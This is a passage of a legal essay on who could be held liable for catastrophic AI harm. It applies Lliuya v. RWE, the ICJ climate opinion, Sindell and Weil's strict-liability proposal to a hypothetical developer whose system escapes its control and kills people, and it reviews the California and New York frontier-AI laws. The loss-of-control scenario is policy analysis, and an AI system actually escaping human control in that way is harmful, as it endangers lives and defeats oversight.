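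This reasoning would not make every motorist liable. One person's contribution is too small, according to the court's press release, translated in EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025). Under the same ruling, a large emitter may in principle have to take preventive measures when its emissions threaten somebody's property. If it firmly refuses, a court can order it to bear its proportion of the cost before anyone has spent the money. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that the court also rejected RWE's permits as a defence, holding that official permission to run a power station does not oblige other people to put up with the harm.

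Lliuya still lost because the court found the risk to his house too low. Court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at about 1 percent, and thought the water would be only a few centimetres deep and too slow to damage the building. Lliuya wanted to multiply the probability by two to four to allow for mountains becoming less stable as the climate warms. The court refused, and added that even the adjusted probability would be below 5 percent, which would not be enough.

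Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025) criticises the experts for leaving out rockfalls and for projecting past events into a warmer future. It suggests that a neighbour living closer to the river might have won. RWE (2025) stressed that the attempt to set a precedent had failed. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that the court's remarks about liability in principle are not binding, and Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) notes that the judges never assessed the scientific evidence connecting RWE's emissions to the lake. The case therefore shows that a German appeal court found this kind of claim legally sound, but it does not show that a claimant could prove one.

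### States that contribute to a shared harm

Two months later, in July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave the United Nations an advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. It found that every state has a duty to use due diligence, meaning reasonable care in the circumstances, to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state breaks this duty by failing to take the measures within its power. A state that took reasonable care would therefore not be responsible merely because harm occurred, whereas under the German claim even a careful company might have to pay.

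In its opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice accepted that the damage comes from all states' emissions together, but not some governments' argument that nobody could sort out responsibility when all states both emit and suffer. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the court thought scientists could determine each state's total contribution, and that when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them responsible. To obtain compensation, the injured state must also show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage, as quoted in Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*. The opinion is not binding, and the court did not decide whether any particular state had broken its duty.

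The judges also said that states may have to regulate private companies. If a similar duty applied to AI, a government could not excuse itself by saying it had only stood by. The licensing office in the Delta example would then have to explain why it ordered no extra tests.

### What these rules would mean for AI

If Delta loses control of its own system and the system kills people, Delta is in much the same position as RWE. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated RWE as interfering directly with Lliuya's property because the gases it emits rise, trap heat and melt ice by the laws of nature, without anyone else making a decision. It treated the emissions of RWE's subsidiaries as RWE's own because RWE could tell them what to do. A court would need a further reason to hold a company liable for harm that comes about through other people's actions, and a claimant would have to supply that reason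 in the copy case, where a rival's system kills people.

She might find one in the American rules about people who help each other to do wrong. In *Summers v. Tice*, the Supreme Court of California mentioned a case in which two drivers raced and both were liable for an injury to a third person, although only one had caused it. A person can be liable for knowingly encouraging or substantially helping another's breach of duty. Developers' own warnings about the AI race would help her to show that they knew of the danger. But ordinary competition is different from an agreed race, and on the reasoning in *Sindell*, a rival's use of Delta's methods would not by itself show that the two companies acted together.

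Market share would be a poor way to divide liability among AI developers. It worked for DES because every company sold the same chemical, so a company with twice the sales had done about twice the harm. AI systems are not interchangeable, and a careless company with 5 percent of the customers may create more danger than a careful one with 40 percent. People would also usually know whose system had caused a disaster, but they would find it harder to say how much each developer had hastened it, and sales figures don't measure that.

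The judges in *Sindell* declined to apply an approach that may suit AI better. In 1972 a federal court in New York considered the claims of 13 children injured by blasting caps. Six companies made up almost the whole American industry, followed the same safety standard and left some safety work to their trade association. The court thought the companies might have jointly controlled the risk. If they had, and one of the six had probably made the caps, each would have to prove that it had not made them. The Supreme Court of California thought this approach unsuitable for 200 drug companies under close government regulation, but frontier AI developers are few and more lightly regulated. However, lawyers may advise companies against agreeing on common safety standards if those standards help to make the companies liable for each other's products.

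### Asking a court to punish speed

No well-known lawsuit appears to have asked a court to treat speeding up AI development as a wrong in itself. Claimants have sued over particular products instead. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and alleged that the company had cut short its safety tests of GPT-4o to release it before a Google announcement. The parents use this alleged haste as evidence that OpenAI was careless with one product. Suing OpenAI because its success made Google hurry would be a different kind of claim.

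Such a claim would face obstacles both before and after a disaster. Before one, the claimant would have to show an imminent danger, and Delta's 0.2 percentage points of risk are well below the 1 percent risk that was too low for Lliuya's claim to succeed. The comparison is not exact, since Lliuya feared minor flooding in his house and Delta's victims would die. After a disaster, the claimant would have to show that the lost months would have prevented it, and if it had killed everyone, there would be nobody left to sue.

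Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, tried to solve this last problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposed holding developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous systems, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He also wanted courts to award extra damages in smaller accidents to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. Finally, he proposed that the law require developers to carry insurance.

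An invented example shows how the extra damages would work. Suppose a weakness in a system creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, which no company could pay. The expected loss is $100 million. The same weakness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident that victims can sue over. If a court would add $1 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer's expected payment rises by $100 million, which equals the expected loss from the disaster. The developer then has a reason to look for the weakness before release, even though it would never have paid for the disaster itself.

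The proposal depends on small accidents giving warning of large ones, and on judges or juries estimating a probability that experts dispute. It also makes a developer pay for the danger from its own system, but not for leaving everyone else with less time. Liability might still slow a company down, because careful testing takes time. But Delta would pay nothing if its system were perfectly safe and only showed careless rivals what was possible.

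The frontier-AI laws that California and New York passed before 2026 do not fill this gap. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employee whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but generally requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both laws provide for fines.

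Neither law limits how fast a company may make its systems more capable. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Under California's law, a company that promises in its framework to pause must keep that promise, but it can revise the framework if it publishes its reasons. Such laws may still make it easier to prove later what a developer knew, which matters when assigning blame.

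### Liability and blame

A court can make a company pay without finding it blameworthy. CMS notes that the claim against RWE did not depend on fault, and Weil's strict liability would not either. In *Sindell*, a case against drug companies, the judges reasoned that manufacturers can insure themselves and spread the cost over their customers, and that the prospect of paying encourages them to make safer products. These reasons have little to do with blame, and they would be good reasons to make Delta pay for a disaster even if it had done everything we could reasonably ask.

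Someone who owes no compensation may also deserve blame. The doctor who sent the poisoned man home behaved just as badly as if an antidote had been ready in the next room. Like a drunk driver who hits no one, a developer that recklessly risked everybody's lives and by luck harmed no one would owe nothing either.

Legal decisions are more useful for testing excuses. The judges in Hamm rejected the argument that a share of 0.38 percent was too small for liability, even though accepting it would have spared German courts many lawsuits. If the smallness of its share doesn't excuse a company from paying for that share, it is hard to see why it should excuse the company from all blame. Nor can a developer clear itself by pointing out that no law forbids it to hurry, just as RWE could not clear itself by pointing to the permits for its power stations.
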